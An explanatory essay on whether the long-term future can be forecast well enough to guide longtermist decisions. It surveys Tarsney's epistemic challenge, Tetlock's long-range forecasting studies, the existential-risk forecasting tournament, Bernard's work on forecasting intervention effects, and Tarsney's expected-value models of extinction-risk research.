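# Can the long-term future be forecast well enough to guide action?

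## What has to be predicted for the far future to guide action?

Longtermism is the view that, in most of the important choices people face today, what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. Philosophers including Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have defended it, or arguments close to it, since the early 2000s. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (*Synthese*, 2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines the far future as beginning 1,000 years from now.

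The case for longtermism starts from how large the future could be. Even a civilisation that never left Earth could last some 500 million years, until the brightening Sun made the planet too hot for complex life, and one that settled other star systems could draw on vastly greater resources. These are estimates of what is possible, and it is much harder to predict how long humanity will actually last.

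Longtermists usually compare actions by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The size of the future alone therefore can't show which action is best. Suppose one grant will certainly save 300 lives, and another has a one in a billion chance of securing a future that contains a trillion lives. The second grant is better, because it saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If its chance were one in a trillion, it would save only one life in expectation. If it were exactly as likely to destroy that future as to secure it, its expected value would be zero, however many lives that future contains.

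The probabilities in this sum are those that a person's evidence supports, given their limited ability to reason from it. A grant that would in fact save the world gets no credit for that if nobody could have had reason to expect it.

As we look further ahead, there may be more to gain or lose, but we can foresee less, so the argument depends on which changes faster. Tarsney gives several reasons to doubt our foresight. Experts often forecast politics and economics badly, and their accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. In complex systems, tiny differences in starting conditions can become very large later, and if societies behave like that in the respects that matter, we could not feasibly measure the present precisely enough to predict their future. We also know of few people in history who correctly foresaw what their acts would lead to centuries afterwards, though the founders of dynasties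 and family fortunes may be exceptions.

G. E. Moore raised this worry before the word "longtermism" existed. In a passage Tarsney quotes from *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore held that we know far too little about causes to say how the probable effects of two actions differ, except over a short span. He thought that nobody who chose rationally by consequences would be guided by "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". Moore was writing for a different purpose, but his complaint is that we cannot compare the distant effects of two actions, which is not quite the same as being unable to describe the distant future.

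### The research agenda

The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at the University of Oxford in 2018, studied how people who want to do the most good, impartially considered, should set their priorities. Longtermism was its main subject for some years. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) called the claim that we cannot predictably influence the long-term future an important objection. Section 1.8 covers what researchers would need to find out to assess it.

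Greaves and colleagues ask how accurate past forecasts of long-term developments have been. Researchers had only recently begun to track human forecasters systematically, and only over years to decades, so they also ask whether the habits that make for good short-range forecasts help at very long range. Our ability to predictably affect the world plausibly shrinks over time, because later events keep wiping out the effects of what we did, while the importance of affecting it plausibly grows, because civilisation grows. Greaves and colleagues consider it an open problem which of these changes is larger in the long run.

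Unforeseen ideas are a different kind of problem. Evolutionary theory and computing transformed science and society, and forecasters could not have allowed for them without already having the ideas. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Greaves and colleagues ask whether our ignorance of similar future ideas is a major obstacle to predicting the far future, and how much it weakens the case for longtermism.

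Forecasters of the far future are also harder to reward for accuracy. An employer can wait to see whether a forecast of next year's inflation was accurate and pay the forecaster accordingly, but nobody can do that for a forecast about the year 2300, because everyone involved will be dead. Greaves and colleagues raise, without endorsing, the possibility of rewarding honest reports of opinions that no one can check, as in a scheme that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. They also note that economists' standard time-series models often give very simple predictions over long horizons, and that in some economic models short-range prediction is more valuable than long-range prediction.

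In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute replaced its joint agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. The *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) treats forecasting as a partial remedy for missing evidence, especially about unprecedented risks such as those from new technologies. Its open questions include how to select forecasters, reward them and combine their answers into a single judgement. The question about rewarding long-range accuracy repeats the 2020 wording almost exactly, which suggests that four years had not settled it. The *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) proposes a chain of forecasting tournaments, in which each year's forecasters predict the outcome of the next year's tournament. Participants would not have to wait a century for a score, but it is unknown whether such a chain would produce accurate forecasts of the far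 future. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) emphasises possibilities that nobody has yet conceived, and the question of whether some interventions have unusually predictable long-term effects.

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its staff left its agendas online as a guide to work that others might take up.

### Forecasting a state and forecasting an effect

Much of the discussion conflates two tasks, although someone may be able to do one without the other. Forecasting a state S means giving the probability, Pr(S), that the world will be a certain way at a certain date. Forecasting the effect of an action A on S means saying how much A changes that probability, which is Pr(S | A) − Pr(S | not A). A person deciding whether to do A needs the forecast of the effect.

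We do not know what governments or technologies will exist in the year 3000, or what people will believe, but we know that if humanity dies out before then, there will be no people. Philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute use extinction as their example of an effect that persists once it happens, since we can be almost certain that no human life would follow it. Someone who prevents extinction therefore changes the year 3000 in a way we can state today, even though we know almost nothing else about that year. This leaves open whether any particular action makes extinction less likely, whether a humanity that escaped one disaster would survive until 3000, and whether the lives people led then would be good.

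The reverse case, in which people can forecast a state of the world but not how an action would change it, is at least as common. Suppose demographers correctly forecast a world population of 10 billion in 2100. A foundation choosing between a grant for childcare and a grant for contraception would learn almost nothing from this about which grant would change the population, or by how much, because the forecast already accounts for whatever the foundation and everyone else were going to do. A good record at forecasting states is therefore weaker evidence for longtermism than it looks.

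A bad record of forecasting the state of the world is weaker evidence against forecasting an action's expected effect than against forecasting the state itself. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values drift at random, with an equal chance of getting one step better or one step worse in each period. After 10,000 periods the society could easily be 100 steps from where it began, in either direction, and no one could forecast where. But a reformer who moves it up one step today predictably raises its expected position by one step at every later date, because the random steps average out to zero with or without the reform.

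Real societies may amplify small differences. If they do, history with the reform will soon differ from history without it in almost every way, and the reformer may have no idea which is better. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

### Lack of power and lack of knowledge

Tarsney grants longtermists that we should maximise expected value, that value is the total of everyone's welfare, and that rational people can put precise probabilities on outcomes. Anyone who accepts these assumptions but still rejects longtermism must think that the expected benefit we can bring to the far future is too small. There are two ways to argue this.

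According to the control challenge, nothing we could do would substantially improve the far future, even if we were as well informed as possible. According to the epistemic challenge, some actions may improve it, but we cannot tell them apart from actions that would do nothing or make things worse, so no action available to us improves it much in expectation.

The control sceptic denies that, in most choices, any available action substantially raises the expected value of the far future, as calculated from objective chances. These are the real probabilities that each action would lead to each result. The epistemic sceptic makes the same denial only for expected value calculated from the probabilities our evidence supports.

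Suppose a safe's door is welded shut. No visitor can open it, whatever they know. Now suppose the door works, the lock has a million possible combinations, and there is £1 million inside. Any visitor can turn the dial, but one who knows the combination can collect the £1 million, while one who doesn't has an expected gain of £1 from a single try.

Tarsney thinks our position is like that of the ignorant visitor. He imagines an agent with ordinary human powers who knows the objective chance of every consequence of every action open to them. This agent could write a book giving key people and institutions precise instructions for setting civilisation on a good course. To make sure those people listened, the agent could include revolutionary theorems, new scientific discoveries and surprising predictions that came true. It is hard to believe that someone so well informed could find no way to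 do lasting good. Tarsney concludes that if we can find no way, it is because we lack knowledge.

This seems right, though partly because Tarsney defines ignorance broadly. A historian who observes that constitutions rarely last long would not ordinarily think of this as a point about knowledge. On Tarsney's account it can be one, since some very particular sequence of steps might have made a constitution last, and nobody knew what it was. He accepts that worries about whether effects last are often worries about prediction in another form, and that whether the problem is one of control or knowledge makes little difference to someone who has to choose now, because only the probabilities that our evidence supports can guide a choice. The distinction matters more for research, because learning more might help the far future a great deal if the problem is epistemic, but would not help at all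 if the control challenge were correct.

### Four conditions for a lasting difference

Most longtermist proposals aim at what Tarsney calls a persistent difference. They try to put the world in a lasting state, S, when it would otherwise have stayed in a different lasting state. The expected value of trying depends on four things:

- Importance: at any given time, the world is significantly better in expectation if it is in S.
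- Tractability: we can significantly raise the probability that the world is in S at some future time.
- Persistence: once the world is in S, it tends to stay there.
- Complement persistence: if the world is not in S, it tends to stay out of it.

For extinction prevention, S is the existence of an intelligent civilisation. The case for complement persistence is strong because an extinct species does not return, although another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and, from an impartial point of view, might be an adequate replacement. Persistence is more doubtful because a civilisation that escapes one catastrophe is still exposed to the next. If the danger stays high for centuries, averting one disaster extends the civilisation's survival only a little. Importance depends on the future being good on balance. Greaves and colleagues point out that the usual case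 for preventing extinction assumes this. Tractability is mostly a question about the nearer term, such as whether a grant for research on new pathogens makes a fatal pandemic less likely.

Institutional reform has different strengths and weaknesses. For example, campaigners who want to give a country an independent judiciary can judge tractability partly from how similar campaigns have fared. The reform matters, but its importance in any one year is probably modest compared with everyone's survival. To persist, the courts need constitutional protection that is strong enough to withstand a period of bad leadership and flexible enough to adapt when circumstances change. Complement persistence, meaning how long the country would otherwise have gone without the reform, is easy to overlook. If the country would have adopted the same reform a generation later anyway, the campaigners gained it one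 generation of fair trials, however many centuries the courts last.

If the reform had, hypothetically, a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year, it would survive for a century on average. But if the country would otherwise have had a 4 per cent chance of adopting it each year, the reform would make a difference for only about 20 years on average, because the difference ends once the reform is repealed or would have been adopted anyway.

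This requires a judgement of value, a forecast of an effect over the nearer term, and an estimate of how often states of the relevant kind begin and end. That is far less than a description of the year 3000, but it is still a lot to know. Some features of our institutions or values may be about to settle into a form that will last for millennia, and we may have no idea which ones. Persistence also has no value by itself. Tarsney points out that if we bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, it may well still be there in a million years, but the difference this makes is trivial.

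Tarsney concentrates on persistence and complement persistence because doubts about them compound over time, like a discount rate, and can reduce an astronomical estimate by many orders of magnitude. He thinks plausible doubts about importance or tractability are unlikely to reduce it as much. He adds that general doubts about importance or tractability also count against near-term projects. If well-meaning people usually fail to change the world, we should expect less from both a vaccination programme and an effort to prevent extinction, and their ranking stays the same. This second argument is less secure, because researchers can test a vaccination programme in trials, whereas the Global Priorities Institute's economists observe that evidence is especially thin for unprecedented risks and the measures meant to reduce them. Doubts about tractability may therefore count more against the longtermist's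 project.

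## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking specialists in politics and economics to put probabilities on future events, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each specialist forecast about seventeen outcomes for each of four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The forecasts covered periods of 1 to 25 years. By 2005 only a few of the 10-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones, so the forecasts that Tetlock called long-term mostly covered three to five years.

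Tetlock measured two skills, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 70 per cent of the events they call 70 per cent likely should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days, has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

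Tetlock later wrote that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser checked the scores for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found a smaller decline than Tetlock's statement had led him to expect. According to notes published with the article by his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the specialists' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points for forecasts one to two years ahead and about 16 points for longer-range forecasts. Their forecasts accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13 per cent at long range, compared with none for pure guesswork.

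The 2005 study is famous for supposedly showing that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, meaning random guessing, which gets a three-way question right a third of the time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject this reading in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields and simple extrapolation from how often leaders, policies and economic indicators had changed in the past. That result is unflattering, but both are much harder to beat than random guessing. The 2005 study also didn't show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, since it had almost no data on forecasts that far ahead.

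Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, mostly asked about events one to six months away. Some questions stayed open longer, and Muehlhauser's notes chart forecasters' discrimination at different distances from the closing date. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. The project's "superforecasters", picked for their past accuracy, did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer horizons, though one year is too short to tell. This project and Tetlock's earlier study of specialists asked different questions and scored them differently, so their results don't show that ordinary forecasters lose all skill after a year while the specialists kept theirs for five.

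### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. Another 34 took part in 1997, including eleven specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in borders and secession. Both groups estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders.

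Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly. They wanted questions that were neither too hard, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, nor too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb. Three countries on the nuclear list became nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Because two of them were on the list in both years, the three countries account for five of the 42 country forecasts at 25 years, or 12 per cent. Borders changed in nine of 40 cases.

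The main measure was the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a rule that gives every country the true average frequency of change for that period. The rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

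| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: average frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

In forecasts 25 years ahead, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went nuclear and 9 per cent to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 per cent. Both groups were well calibrated, and the specialists' advantage came almost entirely from better discrimination between the two sets of countries. Specialists were also wrong less often when they put a country above 50 per cent, 23 per cent of the time against 45 per cent for the others. On borders,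 specialists had no advantage at any horizon, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes because the engineering needed to build a bomb rests on well-understood science, while political science has no comparable account of what breaks up a state. They also think a few questions would have helped forecasters a great deal, namely whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it felt its existence was threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it from building a bomb. In 1997, one forecaster singled out South Asia and North Korea for largely these reasons. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They do rule out haste as the cause of the difference, because having to judge roughly one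 country a minute handicapped the specialists on both subjects.

Forecasters also had to work out how risk accumulates. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1 per cent annual risk becomes about 63 per cent over a century. Participants' forecasts fit this formula better than simple addition, but most of those who saw a real risk in the first five years raised it too little for the later periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Over centuries, a small error about annual risk, or about how it accumulates, becomes a large one.

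History could easily have gone differently, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if some events had turned out otherwise. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the proliferation specialists' advantage would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired them too, the advantage would have shrunk but not disappeared. If Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, the border specialists would still have had no advantage.

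In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the probability of nuclear war over the next ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the others put it at 13 per cent. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. An expert who is complacent about a catastrophe can have the same record for decades as one who correctly calls it unlikely.

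Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small, that their measure of expertise was crude, and that they had picked easy questions from a fairly calm period. Their probability scale went up in steps of 10 points, so forecasters had to round small risks to zero or 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of answers were zero. The study is also limited as a broad test of foresight because all the successes in predicting new nuclear powers concern the same three countries, two of which tested their bombs within weeks of each other.

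They also extended the trend in errors beyond 25 years. On the fitted curves, the error for border forecasts reaches 0.25, the same as always saying 50 per cent, just after 50 years, while the error for nuclear forecasts is still below that after a century. But always saying 50 per cent is a very poor way to forecast rare events. At 25 years, predicting that no country would ever go nuclear would have given an error of 0.12, about half as large, so the nuclear forecasts could stay below 0.25 for a century without showing any useful skill.

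### Why older forecasts are hard to learn from

People made forecasts about the year 2000 long before Tetlock's studies, and checking them would be much faster than waiting for new long-range forecasts to resolve. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead when making grants. He concluded that he could learn very little from the old forecasting exercises.

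Long-range forecasts are often unclear, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988. Meteorologists were issuing forecasts in those years, but the 1964 forecasters did not specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable, so their prediction can't be marked right or wrong. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 can be compared with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

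Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody kept the right statistics. Past forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who was 50 per cent sure of each, but a terrible one for someone who was 90 per cent sure. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, because no one planned to check their work. The exercises were also seldom designed to show why some forecasters did better than others. Muehlhauser adds that his colleagues write their forecasts quickly, often about unprecedented events, so these may differ too much from past forecasts for the past record to show how accurate they will be.

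The most awkward problem is telling whether a forecast was difficult. In a 2013 study of technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues used random guessing as their baseline. This baseline requires an estimate of how often a random guess would have come true, and Muehlhauser does not find their estimate convincing. He had commissioned a follow-up modelled on their study, with at least 400 long-range forecasts, and its details show how such a comparison can go wrong.

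The follow-up treated every forecast as a guess about when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, forecasters described the antennas that deep-space tracking stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the evaluators recorded an error of 13 years. Other forecasts didn't predict when something would first happen, such as one that the world's population in 2000 would be below seven billion, so comparing them with randomly chosen dates makes little sense. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up.

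### What makes some things predictable

The 1980 population forecast was about 4 per cent too high after 20 years. It was much easier to make because everyone who would be over 20 in 2000 was already alive, and birth and death rates usually change gradually. One good forecast could be luck, but economists have tested the same kind of inertia on a much larger scale.

Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, took long annual records of ten economic variables from up to 18 countries, 136 series in all. They gave simple statistical models only the data up to a certain year and compared the models' forecasts with the later data. For variables that tend to return to an average, a reasonable model forecasts a gradual return. For variables that wander without returning, the best simple forecast is no change, with a range of error that widens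 every year. Both kinds of model were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. Calibration broke down at 50 years, according to the conclusion of an earlier version of the paper, which the blogger himaginary (2026) quotes.

These models succeed because a long record shows how much a variable usually moves, and because the variable keeps behaving in much the same way. Their success is modest, since a model can be well calibrated by giving a very wide range, which may be of little use to a finance minister. The models would be even less useful for events that have never happened before, because there would be no record for estimating how wide the range should be.

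### The tournament on existential risk

Many of the risks that most concern longtermists are unprecedented. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered 172 questions about artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the end of the century, and could try to change one another's minds. One purpose was to find out whether people who forecast the near term well hold different views about the long term.

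The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 short-range questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. In four questions, they forecast when AI systems would reach certain scores on three tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when they would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and specialists had given 24.6 per cent. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent and specialists 8.6 per cent. Both groups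 overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Similar results are common, though. In two year-long tournaments described by UCLA Anderson Review, academic social scientists also failed to beat the public or simple statistical methods.

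Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, which is the most disappointing finding for longtermists. The most and least accurate participants gave similar estimates of the dangers by 2100, so we can't yet use a good three-year record to judge whose estimate to trust. Similarly, Tetlock's nuclear specialists outscored the other forecasters over 25 years, but the two groups gave nearly the same average probability of nuclear war within a century (40 per cent for the specialists and 42 per cent for the others). More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, which will allow a comparison over eight years.

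### Forecasts of what an action will change

Nearly all of these studies scored forecasts of what the world would be like, not of the difference an action would make, as the economist David Rhys Bernard points out in a report to the funding site Manifund. To try to fill this gap, Bernard asked people to forecast the long-run results of randomised trials, which compare people who receive a treatment with people who don't. Experienced forecasters did better than academics, though how much better depended on the measure of accuracy.

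A larger collection, *Forecasting Social Science*, gives some grounds for optimism. It covers 53,298 forecasts of the findings of 100 research projects, 66 of which have reported results. Forecasters tended to overestimate the effects of treatments, but their average forecast was a good guide to which treatments would have larger effects. So people can forecast effects, at least when a researcher has already designed the intervention and will measure the outcome fairly soon.

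Bernard has also estimated how quickly such forecasts get worse with time, in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*. The data come from eight trials of programmes in poorer countries, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, which followed people for 5 to 20 years. The forecasts came from a statistical method that uses other data to estimate how early outcomes, such as school attendance, relate to later ones, such as income. It then uses a trial's early results to predict the later difference between treated and untreated people.

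Long-range questions may be easier or harder than short-range ones, so Bernard compared forecasts of the same outcome made different numbers of years ahead. For example, predicting a ten-year effect from two years of data is an eight-year forecast, while predicting it from six years of data is a four-year forecast. With effects measured in standard deviations, the squared error rose by 0.0009 for each additional year forecast ahead. This is a very slow increase, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.0013 to 0.0031, includes zero.

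Bernard then asked how much weight a forecast should get if the error kept growing at this rate. Suppose that before seeing any forecast we expect an intervention to have no effect on average, and that the true effects of different interventions have a variance of V. If a forecast t years ahead has an error variance of kt, its weight should be V / (V + kt). Bernard's figures are 0.054 for V and 0.0009 for k, so a forecast 100 years ahead gets a weight of about 38 per cent. Someone who sees a forecast that a programme will produce 100 units of benefit in that year should therefore expect about 38. Rethink Priorities reports that the weight falls to 10 per cent after 561 years and 1 per cent after 6,168.

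These numbers depend heavily on how forecasting error grows. With the fastest steady growth that Bernard considers, the weight falls to 10 per cent after 84 years. If the growth speeds up over time, the fall could take only 68 years, and if it slows down, 13,276. Twenty years of data are not enough to tell which is right. Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss the wider question in a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to the chapter, they count nonlinear dynamics among the obstacles to forecasting over decades and centuries. If small differences do grow into large ones in the societies we want to influence, the shorter times are more realistic.

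The formula also assumes that an intervention's possible effects are as widely spread in 500 years as they are today. If their spread grows as fast as the forecasting error, a distant forecast deserves as much weight as a near one. That could be true of an action that changes which of two lasting states the world ends up in. Bernard accepts that a model like Tarsney's, in which later events can wipe out an intervention's effects, may better suit efforts to prevent extinction, but data for such a model would be much harder to find.

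Nobody has scored a set of forecasts with horizons of more than a century, let alone the thousand years at which Tarsney's far future begins. The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war within 100 years run until 2097. By then we will know whether there has been a war, but we will learn very little from that single outcome about whether 40 per cent was a sensible estimate, and nothing about whether any particular treaty or grant had made war less likely.

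## Can the size of the future outweigh our fading influence over it?

Without a record of thousand-year forecasts, nobody can measure how quickly our influence fades over such periods. Tarsney asks instead how slowly it would have to fade for a longtermist project to do more good than one of the best ordinary charities. He first answered this question in a 2019 talk and a 2020 working paper.

He grants the longtermist the use of precise probabilities, total welfare and expected value. But when he has to guess at facts, he tries to pick figures that weaken the longtermist's case, to see whether it still holds.

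Tarsney's example is a foundation with $1 million to give away. It could spend the money on public health in poor countries. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so the grant would save about 333 lives. At 30 years of healthy life each, that comes to about 10,000 healthy life-years, which Tarsney treats as one unit of value. Or the foundation could fund research on new pathogens, to make it slightly more likely that civilisation survives the next thousand years. Tarsney counts only the benefits of this research from the year 3022 onwards. The research is the better grant if the expected value of those benefits is more than one unit.

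### Events that cancel the difference

Suppose the research succeeds, and in 3022 there is a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none. Two kinds of later event could end this difference. A war in 3500 might destroy the civilisation, leaving the world as empty as it would have been anyway. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might later have built a civilisation, so from then on there would have been one either way. Tarsney calls the first a negative exogenous nullifying event (ENE) and the second a positive one. "Exogenous" means only that the event's probability does not depend on which grant the foundation makes, so the war counts even if the civilisation starts it.

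He writes r for the expected number of ENEs per year, counting both kinds. If they happen independently at a constant rate, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If r is 0.001, this probability is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000. The expected benefits therefore shrink by a fixed proportion each year, as they would under a constant discount rate. A healthy year in the distant future still counts for as much as one today, but the foundation's grant is less likely to have made any difference to it.

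Some longtermists think r will fall, because we live in an unusually dangerous period. Tarsney keeps it constant, partly for simplicity and partly because a constant r weakens the case for longtermism. He also notes that people a century ago could not have imagined most of today's risks, so new dangers may replace the old ones. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but perhaps not from engineered diseases. His calculation also starts in 3022, when a temporary period of danger may already be over. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extends a related model to more complicated patterns of risk, persistence and growth.

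### If humanity stays on Earth

In Tarsney's steady state model, humanity never leaves the solar system and produces the same value every year. The expected value of the research is

EV = p × vₑ × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here p is the amount by which the grant raises the probability that a civilisation exists in 3022, and vₑ is how much better each year on Earth is if one does. T is the time when the benefits must end, which he sets at 500 million years, roughly the earliest the Sun could make Earth uninhabitable. For vₑ he assumes Earth keeps producing about as much welfare as today, which is 6 billion healthy life-years a year, or 600,000 units.

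The estimate of p starts from what all of humanity could do. Tarsney thinks that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for the next thousand years, they could surely raise its probability by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would put in about 10¹⁶ hours over that time. A $1 million grant pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total. If every hour does equal good, the grant raises the probability of survival by two trillionths of one percentage point, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

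This is probably too low, because early work on a neglected problem usually achieves more than later work, and research done now can help against disasters throughout the thousand years. Tarsney compares it with figures implied by other estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 estimates for biosecurity imply a p of between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Todd's 2017 estimate for extinction risk in general implies 10⁻⁷. None of these figures comes from observing how often such grants prevent disasters. Tarsney accepts that someone could argue for a smaller p, for example because the world is too chaotic to predict a grant's effects even over decades.

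Multiplying p by vₑ gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ units a year, or about one hour of healthy life for each year that the difference lasts. At that rate, the difference would have to last about 83 million years for the research to match the 10,000 healthy life-years from public health. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, so the research's expected value is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸/r. This exceeds the value of public health only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Even with no ENEs, the research would be worth just six units, because the difference could last no longer than Earth's remaining 500 million years.

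Tarsney considers this threshold extremely demanding. The annual chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it, before we count wars or plagues. But the result depends heavily on his pessimistic figures. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and a future Earth produces a hundred times as much value as today's, the research is worth 0.006/r, and it is the better choice whenever r is below 0.006. That threshold is very easy to meet, since a civilisation with r at 0.006 would have a 45 per cent chance of an ENE every century. The larger p alone, without the hundredfold gain in value, would raise the threshold only to 0.00006.

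### If humanity settles other stars

In the cubic growth model, people eventually spread out from Earth in all directions at a constant speed. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and Tarsney assumes that resources, population and welfare grow with the number of stars inside it. He adds the value of those stars to the equation:

EV = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(s(t − tₗ))] × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

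The function n(x) gives the number of stars within x light years of Earth. Up to 130,000 light years, a distance that includes the whole Milky Way, it is (4/3)πd₁x³, where d₁ is the density of stars in that region. Beyond that, the formula adds stars at the much lower density d₂.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Rise in the probability that a civilisation exists in 3022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
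| vₑ | Extra value on Earth per year if it does | 600,000 units |
| vₛ | Extra value per settled star per year | 30,000 units |
| tₗ | Start of settlement, in years after 3022 | 0 |
| s | Speed of settlement, in light years per year | 0.1 |
| d₁ | Stars per cubic light year, within 130,000 light years | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| d₂ | Stars per cubic light year, beyond that distance | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| T | End of the benefits, when the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |
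| r | ENEs per year | Varies |

The figure for vₛ represents 300 million people around the average star, living about as well as happy people do today. The start date of settlement matters little, since a 500-year delay would lower the value of r at which the two grants tie only from 0.000135 to 0.000133. The speed of settlement matters more, and Tarsney admits that a tenth of the speed of light is less cautious than his other choices.

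| r per year | Steady state (units) | Cubic growth (units) | Time by which 99% of the cubic value has arisen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 | 542 years |
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 | 10,000 years |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 449 billion | 1 billion years |

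A simplification of the equation, which is not in Tarsney's paper, shows why the cubic figures rise so steeply. For r between about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, almost all the value from space comes while people are still spreading through the Milky Way. After t years they have reached (4/3)πd₁s³t³ stars, and the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all time is 6/r⁴. The stars therefore contribute about

8π × p × vₛ × d₁ × s³ / r⁴ = 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / r⁴

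This equals one unit when r is about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, or one ENE every 7,400 years on average. If r is lower, the research beats public health.

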